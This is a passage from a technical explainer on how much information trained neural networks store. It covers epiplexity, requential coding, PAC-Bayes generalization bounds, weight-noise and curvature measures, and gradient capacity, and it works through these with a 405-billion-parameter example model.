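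The researchers compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images. Each character or pixel was one token, and the networks had up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets.

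The area formula gives a similar ranking at a larger scale. With the constants Finzi and colleagues list, a trillion tokens of text give an area of about 9 × 10^10 bits, and a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images give about 5 × 10^9. The loss on images approaches its lower limit much sooner, after which there is little more to learn. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks, while training on images does not.

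Epiplexity can also change when the same data are rearranged. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward. Guessing the moves from the board is harder, and with enough computation the board-first order gave both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the board-first models were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position and about equally good at chess puzzles, so a lower loss doesn't always mean that a model has learned more.

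### The AlphaZero puzzle

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but its trained network has tens of millions of parameters and holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By the usual measures of information, however, it learned almost nothing from self-play.

To show where such knowledge can come from, Finzi and colleagues used simpler systems called elementary cellular automata. An automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

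The results differed greatly between rules. With rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had learned very little. With rule 30, the loss never fell, because the models could find no pattern in the output. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which gave a high epiplexity. This rule creates small moving shapes that collide in regular ways, so a model that can't calculate every step can still predict well by learning how the shapes behave.

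In another experiment with rule 54, some models had to write out intermediate rows before giving the final one. With little computation, they did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They no longer needed the catalog of shapes and collisions, which had been a substitute for that computation.

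A short program can also play chess perfectly. It uses the minimax method, which examines every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player who has to move within minutes therefore needs the knowledge in AlphaZero's weights, which unlimited computing power would make unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's own computation produced this information.

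Epiplexity therefore depends on the time limit. If the limit allows thousands of hours on Google's AI chips, a short program that repeats AlphaZero's training before choosing a move qualifies, and the epiplexity is low. If the limit is a few seconds, that program is too slow, and the best available may be a much longer program that includes trained weights.

### Requential coding

Prequential coding uses far more bits than necessary to describe a model. It specifies the exact training text, although another sample of similar text would have produced an equally good model. At every step, its length also includes the whole gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities, although one batch closes only a small part of that gap. Qiu and colleagues avoid both costs by training the model on text that it generates itself. The procedure uses two networks, a teacher that only the sender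 has and a student that both sides have:

1. The sender trains the teacher on real text. Both sides create identical random students from a shared seed.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. The sender and receiver use the same random number generator, so they can both produce the same series.
3. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each candidate, and picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch statistically equivalent to a sample from the teacher.
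4. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate, and the receiver regenerates it.
5. Both sides train their students on the chosen batch. The sender trains the teacher on more real text, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B. The student gives each a probability of 1/2, while the teacher gives A 3/4 and B 1/4. The sender could accept every A that the student generates and one in three of the Bs, so that three-quarters of the accepted tokens would be As, matching the teacher's probabilities. Encoding each token with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. The KL divergence between teacher and student is only 0.19 bits per token, and with a better selection rule and large batches, the message length comes close to this minimum. If the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, the sender can always accept the first candidate,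 and the message needs almost no information.

The average message for one batch takes at most

KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where KL is the divergence of the student from the teacher over the whole batch. With hundreds of thousands of tokens per batch, the last two terms are negligible. The length of the full code is therefore almost exactly the sum of the divergences during training. Unlike the area above the final loss, this is the length of a real code that a receiver could decode in about the time of an ordinary training run.

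Sending such a message would be impractical, because the number of candidates the sender must examine doubles with every bit of divergence. Measuring its length is much easier. Qiu and colleagues drew each batch from the teacher, trained the student on it and recorded the divergence. This took about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The teacher has to be better than the student for the student to learn anything, but every difference between them adds bits to the code. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removed random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have copied. They also occasionally replaced the teacher with a copy of the student, which they trained on real text until it was as good as the old teacher. The new teacher's predictions were usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's had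 been.

### How compressible trained models are

Qiu and colleagues tested requential coding on models with about 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens. It used between one-tenth and one-hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding. The complete requential code was shorter than a file storing each weight in 4 bits, while the prequential code was longer than a file storing each weight in 32 bits. The area under the loss curve and above the final loss, which isn't a valid code, was also well above the requential code length. Finzi and colleagues found that this area was typically several times larger than the requential code length across their datasets.

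One reason for this difference is that the area corresponds to a teacher that is fully trained from the start, so the student is far from its teacher for most of the run, and each step adds the whole distance between them to the total. If the teacher improves along with the student, it is always only slightly ahead, and each step adds only a small distance.

For models with up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the requential code came to about 1 bit per parameter. Apart from the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, though the total length of the code still grew. Qiu and colleagues also used the code to calculate guarantees on how well the models predict new text.

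Larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes, across a hundredfold range of parameter counts. They learn more from each token, so they need fewer steps to reach that loss, and each step adds bits to the code. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the predictions of up to eight networks with 77 million parameters each, adding networks also reduced the number of bits needed for a given loss, even though it increased the number of weights. Part of the reduction comes from extra computation, because the receiver has to run the larger model or the whole group to decode the message.

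These measurements suggest that the area formula gives too high a figure. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it gives between 5 and 6 bits per parameter with either the unrounded constants or the refit. That is more than the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues could get a model to memorize, and five or six times the requential figure. If the example model's area were too large by the same factor, its requential code would be about 10^11 bits, or 0.2 to 0.3 bits per parameter. This is a rough guess, because the example model is 400 times larger than any that Qiu and colleagues measured, and the factor may change with size. A direct measurement would require training a second model with 405 billion parameters.

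The requential code describes the student, but the teacher may contain more information. If the teacher has memorized a phone number but doesn't produce it in any of the chosen batches, the number adds nothing to the code and the student never learns it. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the code length is therefore enough bits to build a similar model with nearly the same loss, but not a strict upper limit on what the original weights store.

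The length is an upper limit on the information in the student's final weights, but it may be well above the actual amount because the total can only grow during training. If the student learns something and later loses it, the bits for it still count, and Qiu and colleagues have not yet found a way to remove them.

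## Generalization proofs as upper limits on stored information

If a network does well on its training examples and has a short description, it must do nearly as well on new examples from the same source. Since 2017, researchers have used this fact to prove guarantees about real networks. Each proof needs a code length or KL divergence for a working network, and that number is an upper limit on the information stored in that network.

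### Why a short description rules out luck

Suppose someone labels 1,000 pictures "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin. A rule chosen in advance matches all the labels with probability 2^−1,000. 100 bits can describe at most 2^100 rules, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 2^100 × 2^−1,000, or 2^−900. If a 100-bit model fits all the labels, they almost certainly didn't come from a coin. Bernstein and Yue point out more generally that a model that extracts fewer bits than there are yes-or-no labels cannot have memorized them.

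The same counting argument works for real labels. A rule that misclassifies 10% of new pictures gets all 1,000 training pictures right with probability 0.9^1,000, about 2^−152. The chance that any of the 2^100 rules is this bad and still gets them all right is at most 2^−52. The argument fails with 200-bit descriptions, because there are then enough rules for some bad ones to succeed by luck.

The code has to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Otherwise, someone could give the one-digit codeword 1 to whichever model fits best.

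### The bound with round numbers

Most models make some training errors, so the general theorem compares training error with true error, the error rate on new examples. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that the training error on n independent examples is more than t below the true error is at most e^(−2nt²). Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extend this to all models at once. They divide a small failure probability δ among the models, so that a model with code length L gets a share of δ × 2^−L. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

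true error ≤ training error + √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

which holds for every model in the code with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a network is trained on 100,000 images in ten equally common classes, with a training error of 5% and a δ of 1%. If the network has a 10,000-bit description, the square root is 0.186, and the true error is at most 23.6%. This is a useful guarantee, because guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. If the shortest known description is 1 million bits, the square root is 1.86 and the bound is 191%. Researchers call a bound like this "vacuous" because it is no better than guessing. A million bits is the file size of a network with only 62,500 weights of 16 bits each.

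The theorem is a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior probability that each model has before training, here 2^−L. A more general version replaces the code length with the KL divergence between a range of good weights and the reference distribution. For models that make no training errors, Bernstein and Yue use a version without the square root, which limits the average error of all the weight settings that fit the data. In the example above, an information content of 10,000 bits would guarantee an average error of at most about 7%.

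### From handwritten digits to language models

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017. They searched for a distribution of weights that made the bound as low as possible, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts. Their network sorted handwritten digits from MNIST into two groups. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists its error bound as 16.1%. With at most 60,000 training images, a bound that low requires a KL divergence of no more than about 15,000 bits, or just under 2 kilobytes.

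Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used ordinary compression tools instead. They took LeNet-5, an early image network with 431,000 weights, set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero and rounded the rest to 16 shared values. The result took up 8.1 kilobytes, or 6.2 after allowing for the network's tolerance of noise in its weights. They also compressed a network for ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting bound on error was barely better than guessing, although the compressed network classified 65% of the training photographs correctly.

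The 2022 work by Lotfi and colleagues made the codes much shorter by restricting the training itself. Ordinary training can change every weight separately. In low-dimensional training, the network can move only along d random directions:

weights = random initial weights + P × w,

where w is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random table that turns them into changes to all the weights. A seed generates both the initial weights and P, so the code needs to contain only w. For example, a network with a million weights, trained along 1,000 directions with each number rounded to one of eight levels, takes at most 3,000 bits plus a short list of settings. Harder tasks need more directions. Lotfi and colleagues tried several values of d and added the bits needed to say which one they had used.

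For language models, Lotfi and colleagues (2023) had to solve two further problems. The theorem requires an upper limit on surprise, and a language model's surprise has none, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share of equal probabilities for all tokens. With a 1% share and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the surprise at any token cannot exceed about 22 bits. The tokens in a document also depend on each other, so the researchers counted each document as one example. This left far fewer examples and therefore required extreme compression. They combined random directions with LoRA and used at most 200,000 trainable numbers with at most 17 levels each. The code was therefore no longer than about 100 kilobytes, or less than 0.01 bits per weight for a model with 124 million weights.

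| Source | Network and data | Information counted | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Small network, MNIST in two groups | Under 2 KB | 16.1% error | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | 6.2 KB | 46% error | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | 350 KB | 96.5% error | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.38 KB | 11.6% error | 90% |
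| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% error | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MobileViT, ImageNet | 46 KB | About 94% error | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, OpenWebText | At most about 100 KB | 12.1 bits per token | 15.6 bits |

Between 2018 and 2022, the code length for an MNIST network fell to one-sixteenth of its earlier value, on the same dataset. These figures, like all code lengths, do not set a lower limit on how much a network has to store.

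There is a lower limit on the information stored by networks that fit random labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. If someone shuffles the labels and a network still gets them all right, a description of the network also describes the labels, so it must take at least about 50,000 × log2(10), or 166,000 bits. That is about 20 kilobytes, compared with 1.2 kilobytes for the network in the table, which learned the real labels but didn't fit all of them. In the 2022 experiments with shuffled labels, every choice of d gave a bound of 100%.

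The codes also describe only the compressed networks, so the 100-kilobyte limit doesn't show how much an ordinary GPT-2 learned. GPT-2 trained along random directions often wrote ungrammatical text, and its loss on new text was 10.5 bits per token. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size reached 4.35, but the bound on its loss was 70.8 bits, which is too high to be meaningful.

### Counting every token as an example

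In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Tokens depend on the text before them, but once that text is fixed, the next token is a new random draw. Counting tokens allows much longer codes, so the researchers could use released models without retraining them. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits each. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes up 17.5 gigabytes.

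The guarantee is narrower than the one for documents. It covers the model's average loss on the training contexts if the next token after each were drawn again, but not its loss on contexts it has never seen.

As Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compressed models further, the models lost memorized facts faster than they lost the ability to recognize patterns.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let C be the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the size of the vocabulary. Leaving out a negligible term for the failure probability, their bound is

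loss ≤ training loss + C × ln V + (Σ + √2) × √C + loss from rounding,

where Σ measures how far the model's surprises stray from the values it expects. The largest term is now proportional to the code length instead of its square root, which helps because C is well below 1.

They tested the bound on the Pythia family of language models, using versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight, with the weights rounded to 4 bits. Rounding failed on the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, so they left it out. For a typical model with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, they calculated that the bound's other terms add about 1.8 nats to the training loss, which is about 2 nats. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats.

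### Bounds from requential codes

A 4-bit code uses 4 bits per weight no matter how little the model has learned. With this code and 20 tokens per weight, the terms that depend only on C and V total about 2.0 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary, regardless of model size. They would total only about 0.64 nats at 1 bit per weight, which is roughly the length of the requential codes in the previous section.

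Qiu and colleagues put their requential code lengths into this bound and compared the results with an ideal 4-bit code, which they assumed could round the weights without losing accuracy. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the requential code gave the better bound. The bound also improved with scale, because the code length grew more slowly than the number of weights. If that trend continued indefinitely, the upper limit on the gap between training loss and true loss would shrink to zero. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues had predicted the same using the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is not the length of a valid code.

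The requential bound's advantage was clearest when the amount of data stayed fixed. With 2 billion characters of web text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 possible characters would give 4.56 nats. For the largest of these models, a bound based on storing each weight in 4 bits would exceed the training loss by more than 2 nats per character, even if rounding the weights did not increase the loss.

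Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the growing code length raised the bound faster than the falling loss lowered it. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting, in which the model memorizes details that don't help with new text. A 4-bit code could not have been used to detect this, because its length stays the same however many times the data is repeated.

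The rise in the bound doesn't prove that the loss on new text rises after one pass, because an upper limit can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same or falls. Part of the increase may come from information that the model learned and then forgot, since the requential code never gets shorter.

### Information hidden in the reference

A short code can be misleading if the reference already contains what the network learned. In the extreme case, someone could train a network, make it the reference and then describe it in zero bits.

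Some of the lowest published bounds use a prior trained on part of the data and are calculated on the rest. This method lowered Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 error bounds from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and from about 94% to 40.9% on ImageNet. These guarantees are valid because the prior doesn't depend on the data used for the bound. But Lotfi and colleagues found that almost all the learning had happened while training the prior, and the KL divergence was often close to zero. The bound was then essentially an ordinary test on held-out data, which doesn't measure how many bits the network contains.

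A pretrained starting point has the same effect. In the 2023 experiments, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. The error bound was 35% with a pretrained model and 72% with a randomly initialized one, while guessing would give a 50% error rate. The code for the pretrained model covers only the changes made during fine-tuning, so it leaves out the information about English already stored in the pretrained weights.

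Even a randomly initialized network contains some human knowledge, because people designed it. LeNet-5 was built for reading handwriting, and describing its design might take a few hundred bytes. That would add substantially to a 0.38-kilobyte code, but it is negligible for a large language model.

Requential codes avoid the problem of a trained reference because they start from a random network and count all the information the teacher passes to the student.

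### The bound for the example model

At 4 bits per weight, the example model would occupy 1.6 × 10^12 bits, or about 200 gigabytes. Dividing this by 15.6 trillion training tokens gives a C of about 0.072 nats. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and Σ at 0.27, the level it approached in the larger Pythia models, the bound is about 1.3 nats above the training loss, plus any increase in loss from rounding the weights. The training loss is probably about 1.8 nats, so the bound is a little over 3 nats, compared with 11.8 for random guessing. This calculation treats all the training tokens as new text, although some were probably repeats.

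The bound would be non-vacuous even without compression. The full file, with 16 digits per weight, adds about 4.3 nats, for a total of about 6. With 39 training tokens for every weight, a non-vacuous bound is therefore weak evidence that a model has a short description. If the rough guess of 10^11 bits for a requential code is right, a student with the same training loss would have a bound only about 0.2 nats above that loss.

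If rounding the weights to 4 bits raises the loss only slightly, a model with nearly the same loss needs at most 1.6 × 10^12 bits of information. The original weights may contain more.

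## Weight noise and curvature: how precisely training fixes each parameter

A 4-bit or 16-bit file gives every weight the same number of digits, but some weights need far fewer than others. If a weight can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without affecting the network's predictions, most of its digits are wasted. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, used this to measure the information in weights. They added random noise to each weight and adjusted both the weight and the amount of noise during training. A weight that tolerates more noise contains fewer bits.

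### The cost of one noisy weight

Suppose the reference distribution for a weight is a bell curve (Gaussian) centered on zero with standard deviation P. After training, a narrower bell curve describes the weight, with center m and standard deviation T, the tolerated width. The cost of the weight is the KL divergence between the two curves, which in bits is

log2(P/T) + 0.72 × ((T² + m²)/P² − 1).

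The first term comes from the heights of the curves, since a bell curve half as wide is twice as tall. The second comes from their exponents. The reference curve's exponent at a value w is w²/2P² in nats, and its average over the noisy weight's values is (m² + T²)/2P². The average for the weight's own curve is 1/2. Subtracting this 1/2 from the reference curve's average and converting to bits gives the second term.

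If P matches the overall spread of the noisy weights, T² + m² averages to P² across the network, so the second term averages to zero. The average number of bits per weight is then log2(P/T), the number of times the range has halved. The table shows this for three weights with P = 1.

| Weight | Value m | Tolerated width T | log2(P/T) | Full cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1/64 | 6 | 6.69 |
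| B | −0.2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.35 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | 8.04 |

Storing the same three weights at 16 digits each would take 48 digits. Weight C needs no digits because any value drawn from the reference distribution works.

### Getting bits back

A receiver can't use a range, so the sender has to choose one precise value from it, which takes many digits to transmit. Hinton and van Camp showed how the sender can recover the extra bits. In the earlier example, a weight has 1,024 equally likely values, 64 of which work equally well after training. The receiver already has the training inputs but not the correct outputs.

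1. The sender takes six digits from some unrelated message, such as a compressed photograph, and uses them to choose one of the 64 good values.
2. The sender transmits the chosen value, which takes ten digits.
3. The sender transmits corrections to the network's predictions, so the receiver now knows all the correct outputs.
4. The receiver runs the same training program on the same data and finds the same 64 good values.
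5. The receiver looks up which of the 64 the sender chose, and so recovers the six digits of the photograph.

Sending the weight took ten bits, but six of them also carried part of the photograph. The weight therefore added only four bits to the message, which equals the KL divergence. The receiver can recover the photograph's six bits only if the sender also transmits the training outputs, which the receiver needs to work out the range.

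Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a small network that predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules. It had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. Without noise, its squared error on new molecules was 97% of the error from always guessing the average. Training it to minimize the combined code length of the weights and the corrections reduced this to 29%, compared with 32% for weight decay.

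However, the shortest code they found was for a useless network that always guessed roughly the average. They called this a "serious embarrassment" for either the description-length principle or their way of describing weights. To avoid that network, they counted only 5% of the weights' code length at first and gradually raised this to 100%.

Their code treats the noise in each weight as independent, so it can use more bits than necessary. For example, if a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, changing either one alone affects the prediction, but changing both by equal and opposite amounts does not. The code still has to specify both weights precisely, although only their sum matters. Their exact calculations also worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) extended the approach to most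 kinds of network.

### From curvature to bits

The tolerated width can also be calculated after ordinary training. Near a minimum of the loss, moving a weight by a distance d raises the average loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature. With n training examples, noise of width T therefore adds ½nhT² nats to the total loss. Wider noise makes the weight cheaper, and the best compromise is

T = 1/√(nh).

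With a curvature of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, T is 0.1. Four times as much data would halve T and add one bit to the weight. In general, each weight takes ½ log2(n) bits, plus an amount that doesn't grow with the data.

Researchers often replace the curvature h with the Fisher information F, which measures how sharply the predictions change when a weight changes. For a small shift d in the weight, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½Fd² nats. If a network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly, F and h are almost equal.

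For many weights, F is a square table with one row and one column per weight. Achille and colleagues derived a formula for the KL divergence in this case. If loss and information count equally, and P matches the spread of the weights, it is approximately

information ≈ ½ log2 |I + P²nF|,

where I is the identity matrix and the bars stand for the determinant. This amounts to finding combinations of weights that affect the loss independently, calculating ½ log2(1 + P²nF) for each, and adding up the results. For the two weights above, the sum would cost bits and the difference would be free.

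The total depends heavily on the reference. Doubling P adds almost one bit for every combination that the data determine well, so widening the reference can make the total arbitrarily large. A Gaussian reference can also be a poor choice at any width. Achille and colleagues tested this on a model with a single parameter that learned the average of 100 numbers, where many parameter values gave the same answer. After adding noise of the tolerated width to the parameter, they estimated its mutual information with the data at about 4 nats, or 6 bits, whereas the best Gaussian reference gave 4,000 to 5,000 nats.

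### Real and random labels

Differences between two networks are more reliable than totals, because an unknown constant in the reference cancels out. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto used this to measure the cost of memorization. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to minimize

loss + β × information in the weights,

where β sets the price of information. Memorizing a random label from ten classes lowers the loss by at most 2.3 nats and requires at least 2.3 nats of information. It is therefore worthwhile only if β is below 1.

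The networks behaved much as predicted. With 10,000 random labels, three architectures switched abruptly from memorizing everything to memorizing almost nothing as β approached 1. With real labels, the networks could still fit the data with β well above 1, because one learned pattern helps with many images.

Achille and Soatto then fixed β at 0.1 and replaced a growing share of 30,000 labels with random ones. Fully random labels required about 3 nats (4.3 bits) more per image than real ones, or roughly 130,000 bits in total. Each random label contains 3.3 bits, so the measure was too high by about 30%, or somewhat more if the real labels also took up some bits. An overestimate is expected because the measure is an upper limit.

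### Fisher information during training

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy on new images still improved slightly. They interpreted the fall as forgetting, in which the network discards details it no longer needs. When they blurred the images early in training, Fisher information rose higher and stayed high even after they restored the sharp images. A network that saw blurred images for more than the first 40 to 60 passes through the data never fully recovered.

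The fall in Fisher information is only limited evidence that the network lost information. The full table was too large to compute, so the researchers mostly tracked its trace, which adds up the sensitivities instead of their logarithms. A few very sensitive weights can dominate this sum while contributing few bits. An approximate log-determinant showed the same trend, but the classifier's growing confidence could also explain it. As a classifier becomes more confident, its probabilities approach 0 or 1 and respond less to small changes in the weights, so Fisher information can fall even if the network has lost no information.

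### Does curvature mean anything?

Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights leading out by 10 leaves the network computing the same function. But the outgoing weights now tolerate only a tenth as much noise, and their curvature is 100 times higher. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to prove that a network at almost any minimum has an equivalent with arbitrarily high curvature. They concluded that flatness, in most of its usual definitions, cannot explain why networks do well on new data.

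The same rescaling can change a bit count without changing the function. Suppose a unit has three incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Rescaling lowers log2(P/T) by 3.3 bits for each incoming weight and raises it by 3.3 bits for the outgoing one, so the sum drops by 6.6 bits. Dinh and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't depend on the choice of scale. It changes only if the reference distribution isn't rescaled along with the weights.

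This is less of a problem for an upper limit on information, because two weight settings that compute the same function can have codes of different lengths, and the shorter code is enough to describe the function. Achille and Soatto similarly point out in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that a flat minimum has low information, but a sharp one need not have high information. Their measure uses noise proportional to each weight, so rescaling the weights doesn't change it. However, the matching reference distribution spreads its probability evenly over all orders of magnitude, so it has no finite total, which is the source of the unknown constant.

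*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the curvature, so the objection would apply equally to training by gradient descent. This supports using curvature in practice, but it doesn't make any particular curvature value meaningful. Other researchers have looked for better measures, such as the one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

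Achille and colleagues combined curvature with a test of how much the final weights depend on the data. They trained a network twice to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the same seed but replacing one training image for the second run. Replacing the image moved the final weights only a short distance compared with the tolerated width, which suggests that the network had not memorized it. Rescaling would stretch both distances equally, so it would not affect the comparison.

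### Valleys flatter than a parabola

Adding ½ log2(n) bits for each of d weights gives (d/2) log2(n), the classical estimate of a model's code length. This estimate assumes the loss curves upwards in every direction. In a neural network, changing some combinations of weights has no effect, and changing others has so little effect near the minimum that the curvature is zero.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles such cases by measuring the volume of good weight settings instead of curvature. If the loss rises as w², the range of w that keeps the rise below a tolerance ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2). Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 16 shrinks the range by a factor of 4, so specifying w takes two more bits. If the loss rises as w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the same reduction takes only one more bit. In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where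 λ is called the local learning coefficient of the trained network. For a bowl with d dimensions, λ is d/2, and for a network with many flat directions it can be far smaller. Smoothly rescaling the weights doesn't change λ.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that there is a two-part code whose leading term is λ log2(n) instead of (d/2) log2(n). The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can match the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption strictly holds for language models.

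The researchers then estimated λ for the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at several points in training. Starting from the trained weights, they took many small noisy steps, with a constant pull back towards the starting point, and measured the average rise in loss. In a perfect bowl, each direction contributes the same amount to this rise, and flatter directions contribute less. They also rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels to find the fewest that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token.

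Models with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. A straight line fitted to each model over selected stretches of training accounted for at least 98% of the variation. Low-rank compression gave broadly similar results, although the largest model's compressibility stopped changing late in training. Noise proportional to each weight also did more damage at higher λ, but noise of the same size on every weight showed no clear pattern.

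The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated λ and the required number of levels both rose during training, and plotting the levels against training time gave very similar curves. The theory also predicts that λ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of levels, but the researchers fitted the number itself. The study supports using λ to follow one model through training, but not to count bits. The estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues describe such values as unrealistic. The estimates also changed with the sampling settings, and the only setting that theory recommends was too unstable to use.

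### Very wide networks

Bernstein and Yue avoided curvature by calculating the probability that a random network fits the training data. This is possible for infinitely wide networks because their outputs on the training examples follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture and the inputs determine how strongly the outputs for any two examples are correlated.

Labels take fewer bits to learn when they match how similarly the network treats the inputs before training. For example, a classifier might answer yes when its output is positive and no otherwise. Given two images with a correlation of 0.5, a random network answers yes to both with probability 1/3, so learning that both answers are yes takes log2(3), or about 1.6 bits. It answers yes to the first and no to the second with probability only 1/6, so learning those labels takes about 2.6 bits.

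For n examples, let Σ be the table of correlations and c the list of labels, written as +1 or −1. Bernstein and Yue proved that the information content in nats is at most

n/5 + |Σ|^(1/n) × [(1/2 − 1/π) tr(Σ⁻¹) + (1/π) cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where tr is the trace. If the outputs are all uncorrelated, this comes to 0.7n nats, just above the true value of one bit (0.69 nats) per label. If outputs correlate perfectly within each class and are exact opposites between classes, the true cost is one bit for the whole dataset. The bound can't show this, since it never falls below n/5 nats, or 0.29 bits per label.

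They also estimated the exact value by random sampling and used it to calculate upper limits on the error for handwritten digits. The limits were well above the actual error of trained networks, but below the error from guessing. They were lower for telling zeros from ones than for sorting all ten digits into odd and even. For random labels, which can't be predicted better than by guessing, the limit was above the error from guessing.

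### No usable total for the example model

The classical formula fails for the example model. With 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives ½ log2(n) = 21.9 bits per weight, or 8.9 × 10^12 bits in total, which is more than the model's 16-bit file holds. The log-determinant formula could give a lower figure, but it requires a table with 1.6 × 10^23 entries.

The local learning coefficient, λ, would avoid the table, but current estimates of it are far too low to be credible. A value of 500 would give a leading term, λ log2(n), of about 22,000 bits, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's smallest models, with a million weights, stored about 2 million bits of biographical facts. Even an exact λ would not be enough, because the leading term leaves out a part of the code length that doesn't grow with the data and could be very large.

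Bernstein and Yue's formula covers only yes-or-no labels and networks that fit all of them, so it doesn't apply to a language model that assigns probabilities to 128,000 tokens. The formula's table of correlations would also need a row for every training example.

Hinton and van Camp's original method could still give an upper limit. For the best choice of noise, the theory above predicts that the total loss rises by at most half a nat per weight, which is about 0.013 nats per training token. Someone could add noise to the example model's weights until its loss rose by that much, then calculate the KL divergence. If that noise were a tenth as wide as the spread of the weights, which is an assumption that hasn't been measured, the result would be about 3.3 bits per weight, or 1.3 × 10^12 bits.

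## What one training token can convey through a gradient

Text affects the weights only through gradients, so any limit on what each gradient can convey also limits what training can add. A gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, that the training program calculates from a batch of text. For the example model, each gradient has 405 billion numbers and takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 binary digits per number. Meta's run used more than a million gradients. If every digit were new information, a single training step could fill the model's file.

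For most of the run, however, each gradient came from a batch of 16 million tokens. At 17 bits per token, the batch takes up about 34 megabytes.

### Why a huge gradient carries few bits

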